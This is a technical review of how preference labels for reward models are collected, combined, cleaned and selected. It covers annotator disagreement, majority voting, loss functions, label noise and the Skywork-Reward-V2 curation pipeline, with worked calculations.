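Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table supports the weaker claim that a reader can find a sensible reason for most strong disagreements. It has no category for carelessness or for answers of nearly equal quality, and most pairs of answers differ in length or format whether or not that difference decided anyone's choice. Zhang and colleagues also agreed only moderately with one another on the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). To separate taste from inconsistency, researchers would have to ask the same annotators again and see whether the disagreements persist.

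### More labels per pair, or more pairs?

A team that can afford 3,000 labels could label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. If each label is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right when all three labels are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

The choice is therefore between 3,000 pairs at 70% and 1,000 pairs at 78.4%.

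For training, the larger set is usually better if new pairs are cheap. Suppose the shorter answer is truly better in 55% of pairs, and the reward model has to learn this weak tendency. With single labels on 3,000 pairs, the shorter answer would be preferred in 52% of them, which is 60 more than half, or 2.2 times the standard deviation expected from chance. With majority labels on 1,000 pairs, it would be preferred in 52.8%, which is 28 more than half, or 1.8 standard deviations. The larger set also covers more topics.

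Repeated labels are better when pairs are expensive to produce. On the same assumptions, three labels per pair become the better choice once a new pair costs about as much to produce as to label once (own calculation). Sampling two chatbot answers costs far less than one label, but a specialist's prompt or a long agent task may cost more. Repeats also make sense for test sets, where each wrong label lowers the highest accuracy a model can score, and for a sample of the training data, because single labels cannot reveal disagreement.

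Collecting a third label only when the first two differ gives the same majority of three with fewer labels. If each label is correct 70% of the time, 42% of pairs need a third, so 3,000 labels cover about 1,240 pairs at the same 78.4% accuracy.

When annotators' errors are not independent, a majority vote can make some labels worse. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the pairs, but only 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because a confident tone leads them to miss a factual mistake. Their average accuracy is still 70%. A majority vote of three raises this to only 76.0%, and on the difficult fifth it lowers accuracy from 30% to 21.6%. Adding more annotators makes the labels on those pairs less accurate while making them look more certain. An annotator who can check the fact would help more.

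If people differ in taste, the same formula shows how majority voting removes the minority's preference from the labels. When 70% of people prefer A, a majority vote among three annotators picks A 78.4% of the time, and a vote among 101 picks it almost always.

### What to do with contested pairs

One position is to drop them. Wang and colleagues argue that a large spread of labels suggests that the task was too subjective or that some annotators missed something important. They also excluded pairs whose combined preference came out neutral from reward-model training. (The next section looks at what such filtering does to the reward model.)

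One reason to keep a record of how annotators disagreed is that the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score. If five annotators choose A and five choose B, the model learns equal scores, whether the annotators had real but opposing preferences or saw no difference and chose at random. So the scores cannot distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that half of people love and half dislike.

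Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict a mean and a spread for each answer's reward, so the difference between two answers' rewards also has a distribution. A difference below 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts a tie from 68% of annotators and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts a tie from 20% and a strong preference for each answer from 23% (own calculation). Training fits these predictions to the annotators' labels.

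On MultiPref, this model predicted annotators' choices as well as a Bradley–Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%), but it was better at finding strongly contested pairs. Given one contested and one uncontested pair, it would identify the contested one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the Bradley–Terry model and 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for choosing pairs to review, but not for removing pairs automatically.

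Contested pairs also distort evaluation. A judge model named a winner in 73.8% of the contested MultiPref pairs and in 73.1% of the pairs where annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a judge model. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always favoured compliance. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred another response in five of the six. Training a model to ask for clarification would therefore lower its score.

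Neither position suits every pair, because the right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. An expert can settle a factual dispute, and a clearer prompt can settle one caused by ambiguity. Whether to refuse a borderline request is a policy decision, which the team should write into its instructions instead of leaving to whichever three annotators see the pair. When annotators differ in taste, the spread of their labels is itself the finding. Whatever the cause, teams should store the individual labels, since nobody can recover them from a majority vote. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were originally released with only combined labels, and Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements only because the data sets' creators supplied the individual ones.

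### Whose preferences enter the data

A preference data set can only reflect the tastes of the people who label it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three public data sets. HH-RLHF has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, an average of nearly 1,500 each. PRISM, which was designed to include more varied people, has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 annotators. Community Alignment, the paper's own data set, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English.

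HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt, so when two people choose differently, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from their tastes or their prompts. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, so disagreement can be measured directly.

Before collecting that set, the team surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Three of the answers represented the two ends and the middle of a known dimension of values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning. The team scored each person by their average choice and scored 21 language models on their own answers to the same prompts. People's scores varied widely within every country. In English, the models' scores clustered at the secular and self-expressive end and matched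 only 41% of people's.

Some of the variation between people must be noise, because each person's score on a dimension is based on about seven choices, and people choosing at random would also scatter around the middle. A repeat survey would show how much of the variation is stable. The clustering of the models is harder to attribute to noise, because the team sampled every model 20 times.

Recruiting varied annotators isn't enough, because the answers they compare may all express similar values. In 60–80% of cases, four answers sampled from one model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). An annotator who wanted such an answer could not express that preference. For Community Alignment, the team prompted a model to write several answers with different values.

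Curators also have to decide whether the person who wrote the prompt should label the answers. The writer knows what an ambiguous question meant, and a separate annotator cannot easily keep a live conversation going. However, Lambert notes a concern that writers may reward answers that flatter them.

### People and AI models as annotators

AI labels are far cheaper than human labels. Bansal and colleagues paid about 1.3 cents per AI-labeled pair in 2023, while Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. An expert comparison in *GDPval* took over an hour on average, so it would cost at least $28 at those rates. Human data also takes time to arrange. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and a good chance that the team discards much of the early data. Many new projects use AI feedback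 or existing reward models instead. The mix of human and AI labels behind the latest leading models is not public.

AI models now often agree with people as well as another person does. Some comparisons overstate this agreement by scoring models against a majority vote, which is steadier than one person's choice and therefore easier to match. The 72.0% and 56.0% in *STATe-of-Thoughts* differ partly for this reason. The paper also reports a fairer test that removes one person and checks whether that person or the model agrees better with the others. The model did at least as well in 84.1% of cases.

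*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models with crowdworkers on text-labelling tasks from 14 research papers. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement. Average agreement with the human coders was 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowdworkers, and the models agreed with them more than the crowdworkers did in 11 of the 14 papers. Both averages are low, and each paper contributed only 20 texts.

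An AI annotator can do well on average and still be reliably wrong on particular subjects. In the study of ChatGPT users, each pair contained one answer written with access to the user's personal details and one written without. Under ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of pairs and the other in 41.9%. AI judges chose the personalised answer substantially more often than users did. A judge model predicted users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. A small reward model trained on other users' choices predicted them 72.8% of the time, about as often as people repeated their own strong preferences.

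Language models may also be weak at judging tone and suitability. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested 144 configurations on pairs of replies to hateful posts. When both replies answered the same post, the highest kappa between a model and people was 0.245 for coherence and only 0.035 for suitability. Most of the best results came from open models that are now fairly old, so newer ones may do better.

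If one judge model labels the whole data set, its blind spots affect every label, just as a single annotator's would. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, which labelled several popular data sets, also tends to prefer its own answers.

### Sending some pairs to people

A team can let a model label most pairs and pay people to check the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLTHF* on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. They had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on the labels. Because the reward model learned the patterns common to most labels, a label was suspect if the winner it named scored lower than the loser, or only slightly higher. People relabelled pairs from this group. Where the reward model's scores contradicted GPT-4o's label most strongly, the researchers reversed the label without human review.

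The team trained the next reward model on the human labels, repeated to give them more weight, and on the GPT-4o labels that seemed most reliable. They left out the doubtful pairs that nobody had checked and repeated the cycle up to five times. With human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's test accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels on 7% of TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The team then used these reward models to label the full data sets and tuned policies with DPO. The table gives win rates against a supervised model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

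| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on suspicious pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

A few human corrections, even well-targeted ones, have little effect if the errors around them stay in the training set. When Xu and colleagues kept the targeted human labels but removed the extra weighting and stopped leaving out doubtful pairs, accuracy on HH-RLHF after five rounds was 75.8%, compared with 87.7% with both steps and 75.7% with no human labels at all.

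The accuracy figures also suggest that the reference labels were unusually consistent. A reward model trained on the fully relabelled HH-RLHF data reached 91.8% accuracy. Under the independent-error formula, this is possible only if at least 91.8% of the test labels are correct, and two annotators with that accuracy would agree on about 85% of pairs (own calculation). People comparing open-ended answers usually agree much less often. The experiment is good evidence for routing when the labels follow a stable standard, but the gains would probably be smaller on pairs that people disagree about.

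Disagreement between AI judges is a simpler signal for deciding which pairs to send to people. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three models compared corrections of ungrammatical text. Four people then judged 50 pairs on which the models were unanimous and 50 on which they split. Where the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it in 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split pairs. A team that sent only the split pairs to people would still accept a wrong label on more than a fifth of the unanimous pairs.

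Neither signal will reveal a mistake that all the models make confidently, such as overrating personalised answers. Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the pairs that look safest, fewer than 0.1% of the data, to make sure GPT-4o has broadly understood the task. A larger random sample, drawn separately for each kind of prompt, would be more likely to reveal shared mistakes confined to one subject.

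## How do label format and cleaning change the reward model?

A reward model can learn only from the information its loss function uses. If the loss uses only which answer an annotator preferred, the strength of that preference is lost. Cleaning separately determines which labels are used in training.

### What each loss uses and discards

Ratings allow regression. The reward model predicts the rating itself, and training minimises the squared difference between its prediction r and the annotator's rating y:

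$$L_{\text{reg}} = (r - y)^2$$

The best prediction under this loss is the average rating that annotators would give such an answer, so the score has an absolute meaning. HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) trained a model of this kind on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. The loss treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which annotators may not intend. It also misses any preference between two answers with the same rating.

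The Bradley–Terry loss uses which of two answers is better but discards how good each one is. On one benchmark, Wang and colleagues' best comparison-trained model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7, and an answer scoring −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Such scores can be used to pick the best of ten answers to a prompt, but not to apply a fixed cutoff like "keep every answer above 3".

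The plain Bradley–Terry loss also ignores how strong a preference is. Two variants use it. Let m be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and let Δ be the winner's score minus the loser's:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad L_{\text{weighted}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, stays high until the winner's lead is well above m. The weighted loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, has the same effect as putting the pair into the data m times. The slope of each loss determines how hard a pair pushes the two scores apart (own calculations):

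| Model's current gap Δ | Annotator's preference | Plain | Margin | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right order) | Slightly better | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 (right order) | Much better | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −3 (wrong order) | Much better | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

Wang and colleagues favour the weighted loss partly because the margin loss stays high on pairs that the model already orders correctly. In the second row, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94, but their gradients with respect to the reward difference are about the same size. The gradients differ much more on serious mistakes, where the margin loss's gradient can never exceed 1 in size and the weighted loss's can approach 3.

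Weighting also makes the score combine how many people prefer a response with how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60% of annotators find A much better and 40% find B slightly better. The plain loss gives A a lead of 0.41, which matches the 60% vote. The weighted loss counts each vote for A three times and gives A a lead of 1.50, which would correspond to an 82% vote.

### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula covers only two outcomes. A simple extension, which statisticians call the Rao–Kupper model, adds a threshold θ. Annotators name a winner only if the difference they perceive is larger than θ, and otherwise declare a tie. If d is A's score minus B's, then:

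$$P(A) = \sigma(d - \theta) \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-d - \theta) \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

With θ at 1, annotators call two equally good answers a tie 46% of the time. If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, they prefer A 50% of the time, call a tie 38% of the time and prefer B 12% of the time. With a gap of 3 points, they call a tie only 10% of the time. Frequent ties are therefore evidence that two scores are close.

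If a team keeps the plain formula, the way it handles ties changes the gap the model learns. For the pair with a true gap of 1, dropping the ties leaves 50 votes for A and 12 against, and the model learns a gap of 1.43. Counting each tie as half a win for each side still puts A ahead, but with a gap of 0.80 (own calculations).

If annotators who see no difference choose at random, forcing a choice gives the same average result as splitting ties, but with more noise. HelpSteer2-Preference instead instructed annotators to prefer the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied. This makes the labels more consistent, but the reward model learns to prefer shorter answers when it should rate the two equally.

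### What random label flips do

Suppose a fraction e of the labels name the wrong winner, at the same rate for every pair. If annotators would choose A with probability p when they make no such errors, the data show A as the winner with probability

$$\tilde{p} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e$$

For p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, this is 0.74. The Bradley–Terry gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. A is still ahead, as it will be for any flip rate below one half. Other pairs shrink by different amounts at the same flip rate:

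| True chance of choosing A | True gap | Observed chance | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 64% | 0.57 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

When 20% of labels are flipped, an answer that should always lose still wins 20% of its comparisons, so the learned reward gap between two answers cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so the model loses most of the difference between a clear win and an overwhelming one.

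Because of this uneven shrinkage, the order is reliable only for answers that annotators compare directly. Suppose four answers to one prompt have true scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6. Annotators compare the 6 only with the 0, the 4 only with the 2, and the 2 with the 0. If 20% of labels are flipped, the model puts the best answer 1.38 above the worst. It puts the second-best 1.97 above the worst, because two gaps of 2 shrink less in total than one gap of 6. The model therefore ranks the second-best answer above the best, however many labels the team collects (own calculation).

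If the team knows the flip rate, it can put the formula for the observed chance into the loss and recover the true gaps. Christiano and colleagues did this by assuming that 10% of responses were random, equivalent to a 5% flip rate.

The derivation also assumes enough labels to estimate the observed chances. With few labels, flips can also hide which answer is more popular. At a flip rate of 20%, a single label on the 90% pair favours the less popular answer 26% of the time instead of 10%. For close pairs, the number of labels needed to find the better answer with the same confidence grows by a factor of about 1/(1−2e)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%. A large reward model may also memorise individual flips if it trains on them repeatedly. Wang and colleagues found that their comparison-trained models overfitted after more than one pass over the data.

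The derivation applies to label noise but not to deliberate manipulation or systematic bias, which a later section discusses. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) presents a ranking algorithm for deliberately manipulated comparisons. It proves that the algorithm recovers a nearly optimal ranking with high probability, even if the number of corrupted comparisons per answer grows in proportion to the size of the ranking problem.

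### What filtering by agreement does

Filtering by agreement widens score gaps, whereas random flips shrink them. Suppose three people label each pair independently, each choosing A with probability p, and the team keeps only unanimous pairs. The odds in favour of A among the kept labels are p³ to (1−p)³, so the learned gap, which is the log of those odds, is three times what it would be without the filter. For the pair with 20% flips above, the gap rises from 1.05 to 3.14, above the true value of 2.20. The filter also removes more of the close pairs. It keeps 73% of pairs on which each annotator has a 90% chance of choosing A, but only 25% of evenly balanced pairs, whose winners are random.

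Wang and colleagues filtered HelpSteer2-Preference less strictly, but in the same direction. They averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those labels spanned more than two points on the scale from −3 to 3. They also dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, including 6,766 for training. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 after they removed outlying labels and widely spread pairs, and to 0.878 after they also removed the neutral pairs.

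Much of this rise is automatic, since removing labels that disagree must raise agreement among the rest. If three annotators picked from the six options at random, their kappa would be about 0 on all pairs, about 0.83 on the pairs that passed the spread filter, and about 0.86 once the neutral pairs were also removed (own calculation). The final 0.878 is therefore almost no evidence that the labels are good. The share of pairs that failed the filter is better evidence, because only 10% of the real pairs failed, compared with 72% of random ones if each had three annotators. Pairs with four or five annotators pass more easily, so the real difference is smaller.

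Wang and colleagues tested whether filtering improves the reward model using RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The reward model trained with their best method scored 93.7 with all the filters, 92.7 when they put back the pairs whose labels varied widely, and 92.3 when they also averaged all the labels instead of the three most similar. They report no such test for dropping the neutral pairs, the step that removed the most pairs.

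### Comparing the losses on the same answers

HelpSteer2 has both ratings and comparisons of the same answers, so Wang and colleagues could compare the losses more fairly than earlier work had. They started every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They trained some directly on comparisons, and others first by regression on the helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons. The table gives the models' RewardBench scores.

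| Loss | Directly from the language model | After regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well if the loss uses the strength of preference, and that the two kinds of label complement each other. The annotators also wrote reasons for their preferences, but a model trained to write such reasons before choosing scored 88.1, lower than the 90.0 scored by a version trained to name the better answer without giving reasons.

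Most of the gaps in the table are too small to be sure of. The overall score is the average of four category scores. If the categories were equal in size, the standard error of a score of 93 would be about 0.46 points (own calculation). The standard error of a difference between two models depends on how often they fail on the same items. It would be about 0.65 points if their mistakes were independent, and about 0.37 if they gave different verdicts on only 4% of items. A difference therefore has to exceed roughly 0.7 to 1.3 points to be significant at the usual 95% level.

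The 0.3-point gap between regression and the weighted loss is well within this sampling error, which fits the conclusion that the format hardly matters. The 1.2-point gap between the weighted and plain losses and the 0.7-point gain from weighted training after regression may or may not be real. Only gaps of 1.5 points or more are clearly larger than the error, such as regression's lead over the plain loss and the 2.2-point gap between the best and worst methods.

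The published scores also contain other kinds of error. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each method, tested up to four saved versions of each model, and reported the highest RewardBench score. Choosing the best of up to twelve results on the test itself raises every score, though not necessarily by the same amount. They also removed 42 training prompts that shared a phrase with RewardBench, and the best score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. If the overlap is negligible, as they believe, then removing it should have made almost no difference, yet the score changed by more than the gap between regression and the weighted loss.

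The losses also used different amounts of data. Regression used the ratings of the whole HelpSteer2 set, while comparison training used only the pairs left after filtering. The two-stage models used both kinds of label. To test whether the second stage helped because of the new labels, Wang and colleagues replaced the direct comparisons with pairs made from the old ratings. The model then scored 92.9, no better than regression alone, so the direct comparisons probably helped.

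It is also hard to tell how much the loss contributed to other models' results. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, whose developers had GPT-4o label the strength of each preference in an existing set of 80,000 pairs and weighted the pairs accordingly. It reached 95.0 on RewardBench, but it was also far larger than most of its rivals. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared models built on Gemma-2-27B and found that no version with a modified loss beat the original across seven benchmarks. They therefore kept the plain Bradley–Terry loss and worked on the data.

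### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts, the answers or both for over 99% of the pairs. The team curated the pairs in a stage with human annotators and a much larger automatic stage.

In the first stage, language models described the kind of task in each pair, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge it. Human annotators used these descriptions to check a varied sample. They could use search engines and other language models but had to make the final decision themselves, and they discarded pairs they could not decide on. The human-verified pairs formed the "gold" set. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set, which the team used to train a reward model.

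The team then tested this reward model on the gold set and used the results to decide how many similar pairs to take from the unverified pool. They took eight for each gold pair the model got wrong. For pairs it got right, they took fewer as its confidence rose, with four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. A group of language models voted on the labels for the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team repeated this cycle eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

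Fewer than 20 human annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months. The total, about 80,000 to 120,000 labels (own calculation), is a tiny fraction of the final data.

The second stage had no human annotators and applied two consistency filters to the remaining tens of millions of pairs:

- The best reward model from the first stage scored both answers. If it gave the recorded winner more than a 50% chance, the pair stayed in without further checks. Otherwise, language models relabelled it, again with human-labelled examples in the prompt.
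- A separate "gold" reward model, trained only on the human-verified pairs, also scored the answers. A pair passed this filter if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best reward model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed without any new labelling.

The process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. In a further experiment, the team swapped the winner and loser in discarded pairs and added them to the training data.

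The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, and the version with the flipped pairs averaged 88.6. INF-ORM, the best earlier open model in the comparison, averaged 73.8, and an older Skywork model built on the same Llama base averaged 69.1. The base model also mattered, since an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the same data averaged only 79.3.

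### Which parts of the curation mattered?

Liu and colleagues tested the effects of data quantity and quality on an early version of their data set, which had 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model beyond its starting point. The final training run on curated data passed INF-ORM's average score after about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million. They also trained a model on each of the popular public data sets. The best single set gave an average score of 69.4, and all of them together gave 68.9.

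Another experiment tracked the average score over the eight rounds of the first stage and compared the full method with one that filtered the same data using only language models and a reward model.

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Automatic filtering only | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Automatic filtering, with flipped pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 74.5 |
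| Full curation | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Full curation, with flipped pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

Flipping the discarded pairs added four points by the last round when people had guided the curation, and almost nothing when they had not.

The human labels needed support to be useful, in the form of extra information and tools for the annotators. In a separate test of the first round, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when annotators also saw the written descriptions, and to 74.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. The same annotators worked under all three conditions, with a different subset of pairs for each. Models trained on these subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators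 may not be real, but the 3.2-point gain with full support is much more convincing.

Liu and colleagues also re-labelled the gold set by several methods and measured how often the new labels matched the existing ones. On objective questions, unaided people matched 81% of the gold labels, language models alone matched 75%, and language models with retrieved human examples matched 93%. Annotators had used language models and search tools to produce the gold labels, so the comparison favours methods that do the same and does not show that the last method is more accurate than people.

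### When a model filters its own training data

Both filters in the second stage are more likely to keep a label when a reward model already agrees with it, so they can discard correct labels that the model gets wrong. Suppose 80% of the original labels are right, a filtering model is right on 80% of pairs, and their errors are independent. The two agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of the labels on those pairs are right. But keeping only those pairs removes one fifth of all the correct labels, namely those the filtering model gets wrong. The data left for training a new model then contain no correct label that contradicts the old one (own calculation).

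Flipping the removed labels does not help here, because half of them were correct. Flipping helps only if the filtering model is more accurate than the labels. If the model were 90% accurate and the labels still 80% accurate, flipping would be right for 69% of the disagreements.

Filtering works better when the filtering model's errors are independent of the errors in the original labels. If both favour confident answers, for example, they will make some of the same mistakes, and the first filter will let those pairs through unchecked.

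Skywork-Reward-V2 has some protection against this. Language models judge again any pairs that fail the first filter, and the gold model was trained on human-verified labels instead of the data it filters. In its first stage, Skywork-Reward-V2 also looked for the reward model's mistakes and collected more labels for similar pairs. The weaker results of automatic filtering in the table above suggest that this human input was necessary.

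Liu and colleagues tested the filters by asking people to judge samples of the kept and flipped pairs.

| Reward model used as filter | People agree with kept label | People agree with flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork models, combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the filters reduce systematic errors. The test shows that the filters are accurate on average, but the model could still be reliably wrong on a particular subject. If the 8% error rate held for all 14 million discarded pairs, flipping them would reverse about 1.1 million correct labels (own calculation). That would do little harm if the errors were scattered, but could teach the model a false rule if they were concentrated in one kind of question. A breakdown by subject would help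 show whether they are concentrated. Liu and colleagues concede that some discarded pairs are neither wrong nor useless, and that they did not check the flipped pool thoroughly.

The same figures suggest that the original labels were very poor. If the rates held for all 40 million pairs, people would have agreed with only about 59% of the original labels. Even with 41% of labels flipped at random, 12 million labels would be worth roughly 360,000 clean ones for telling close answers apart (own calculation). That should have produced some improvement, but the uncurated data produced none. So the original labels probably contained shared biases as well as random errors, though the estimate is rough.

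Discarding undecidable pairs may also make a reward model worse at judging equally good answers. RewardBench 2, the harder successor to RewardBench, includes a test on prompts with several such answers. The new 8-billion-parameter model scored 81.2 on this test, up from 74.1 for the older Skywork model on the same base. It gained more in mathematics, factual accuracy and following precise instructions, and INF-ORM still scored higher on this test, at 86.2. These results are consistent with a training set that has few near-ties, but INF-ORM's lead could also come from its greater size.

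### Later tests and open models in 2026

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods on four public data sets. It measures policies tuned with DPO, so its results are only indirect evidence about reward models. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the policies' answers.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
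|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Models trained on the same data, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Majority of six public reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six public reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the pairs that a committee of outside models rejected helped on all four datasets. Filtering with models trained on the same data, which comes closest to a model checking itself, had little effect on two datasets and hurt results on one, even though Yeh and Li reported the best of four removal rates for each dataset.

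Flipping pairs was much worse than removing them on two of the sets, which seems to contradict Skywork-Reward-V2. The accuracy of the filters probably explains the difference. Yeh and Li used public reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, and Liu and colleagues found that people agreed with only about 60% of the flips made by older models of this kind. At that rate, removing a pair is safer than flipping it. Yeh and Li also inspected 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee rejected and 50 that it kept. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts for which neither order of the answers gives a useful label, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data.

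These results are limited because a reward model scored the policies, and it may share preferences with the committee of reward models that cleaned the data. Yeh and Li also note that, without known correct labels, they cannot measure how many good pairs each method removed.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, provides a more direct check on Skywork-Reward-V2. It includes a model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on the older Skywork set of 80,000 pairs. This model averaged 66.9 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge content when style favors the worse response. Liu and colleagues reported 86.1 for the same base model trained on their new data. The 19-point gap is too large to be sampling error, but different teams trained the two models, and the new set is far larger as well as cleaner.

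The Skywork-Reward-V2 models still had the highest scores in that paper's comparison table in September 2026, although the table repeats the scores reported by Liu and colleagues, without new measurements. Older data also remain in use. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains its models on 130,000 samples, mostly from the older Skywork set and from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled.

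Open reward models also start from a narrow set of base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied ten from the September 2025 RewardBench leaderboard, all built on Gemma 2 or a version of Llama 3. If part of a reward model's bias comes from its base model, as that paper's title states, cleaning the preference labels may not remove it. Some newer work moves away from a single learned score. For example, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) bases each answer's reward on a rubric, using judge models with access to tools.

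## Which answers should be paired and sent for a label?

Every label costs about the same, but some pairs are far more informative than others. If two answers are nearly equal, the label is close to random, and if one is obviously better, the reward model probably already ranks them correctly. The table quantifies this for the Bradley–Terry model (own calculations). Its last column gives the slope of the loss for an expected label when the model already predicts the gap correctly.

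| True gap in score | One label names the better answer | Labels for a majority that is right 95% of the time | Push from an expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | about 270 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99% | 1 | 0.01 |

When two answers' scores differ by only 0.2, each label changes the model a lot, but 45% of labels favor the worse answer, so most of the changes cancel out. If the difference is 5, nearly every label is right, but the model barely changes. The most useful pairs are those that annotators find easy and the model still gets wrong. Nobody knows in advance which pairs these are, so a selection rule has to rely on estimated scores.

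### The selection rules

Suppose a team has four answers to one prompt, and a rough reward model gives each an estimated score and a plausible range.

| Answer | Estimated score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| C | 0.0 | −2.0 to 2.0 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

The common rules choose different pairs from this list (own calculations):

- Random selection draws any two answers.
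- Best against worst has a judge rate all the answers, then pairs the top one with the bottom one. It needs four ratings here, and thirty if there are thirty answers.
- Most uncertain picks the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict. That is C and D, since the chance that C wins could be anywhere from 18% to 97%.
- Two likely winners picks A and B. Such rules come from research on dueling bandits, where the aim is to find the best option while rarely trying bad ones.
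- Largest expected gap has two versions. DeltaUCB takes the pair that could plausibly be furthest apart, which is A and C, with a possible gap of 5.5. DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws a random score for each answer from its range and keeps the highest, then draws again and keeps the lowest. It picks A and D about two thirds of the time.

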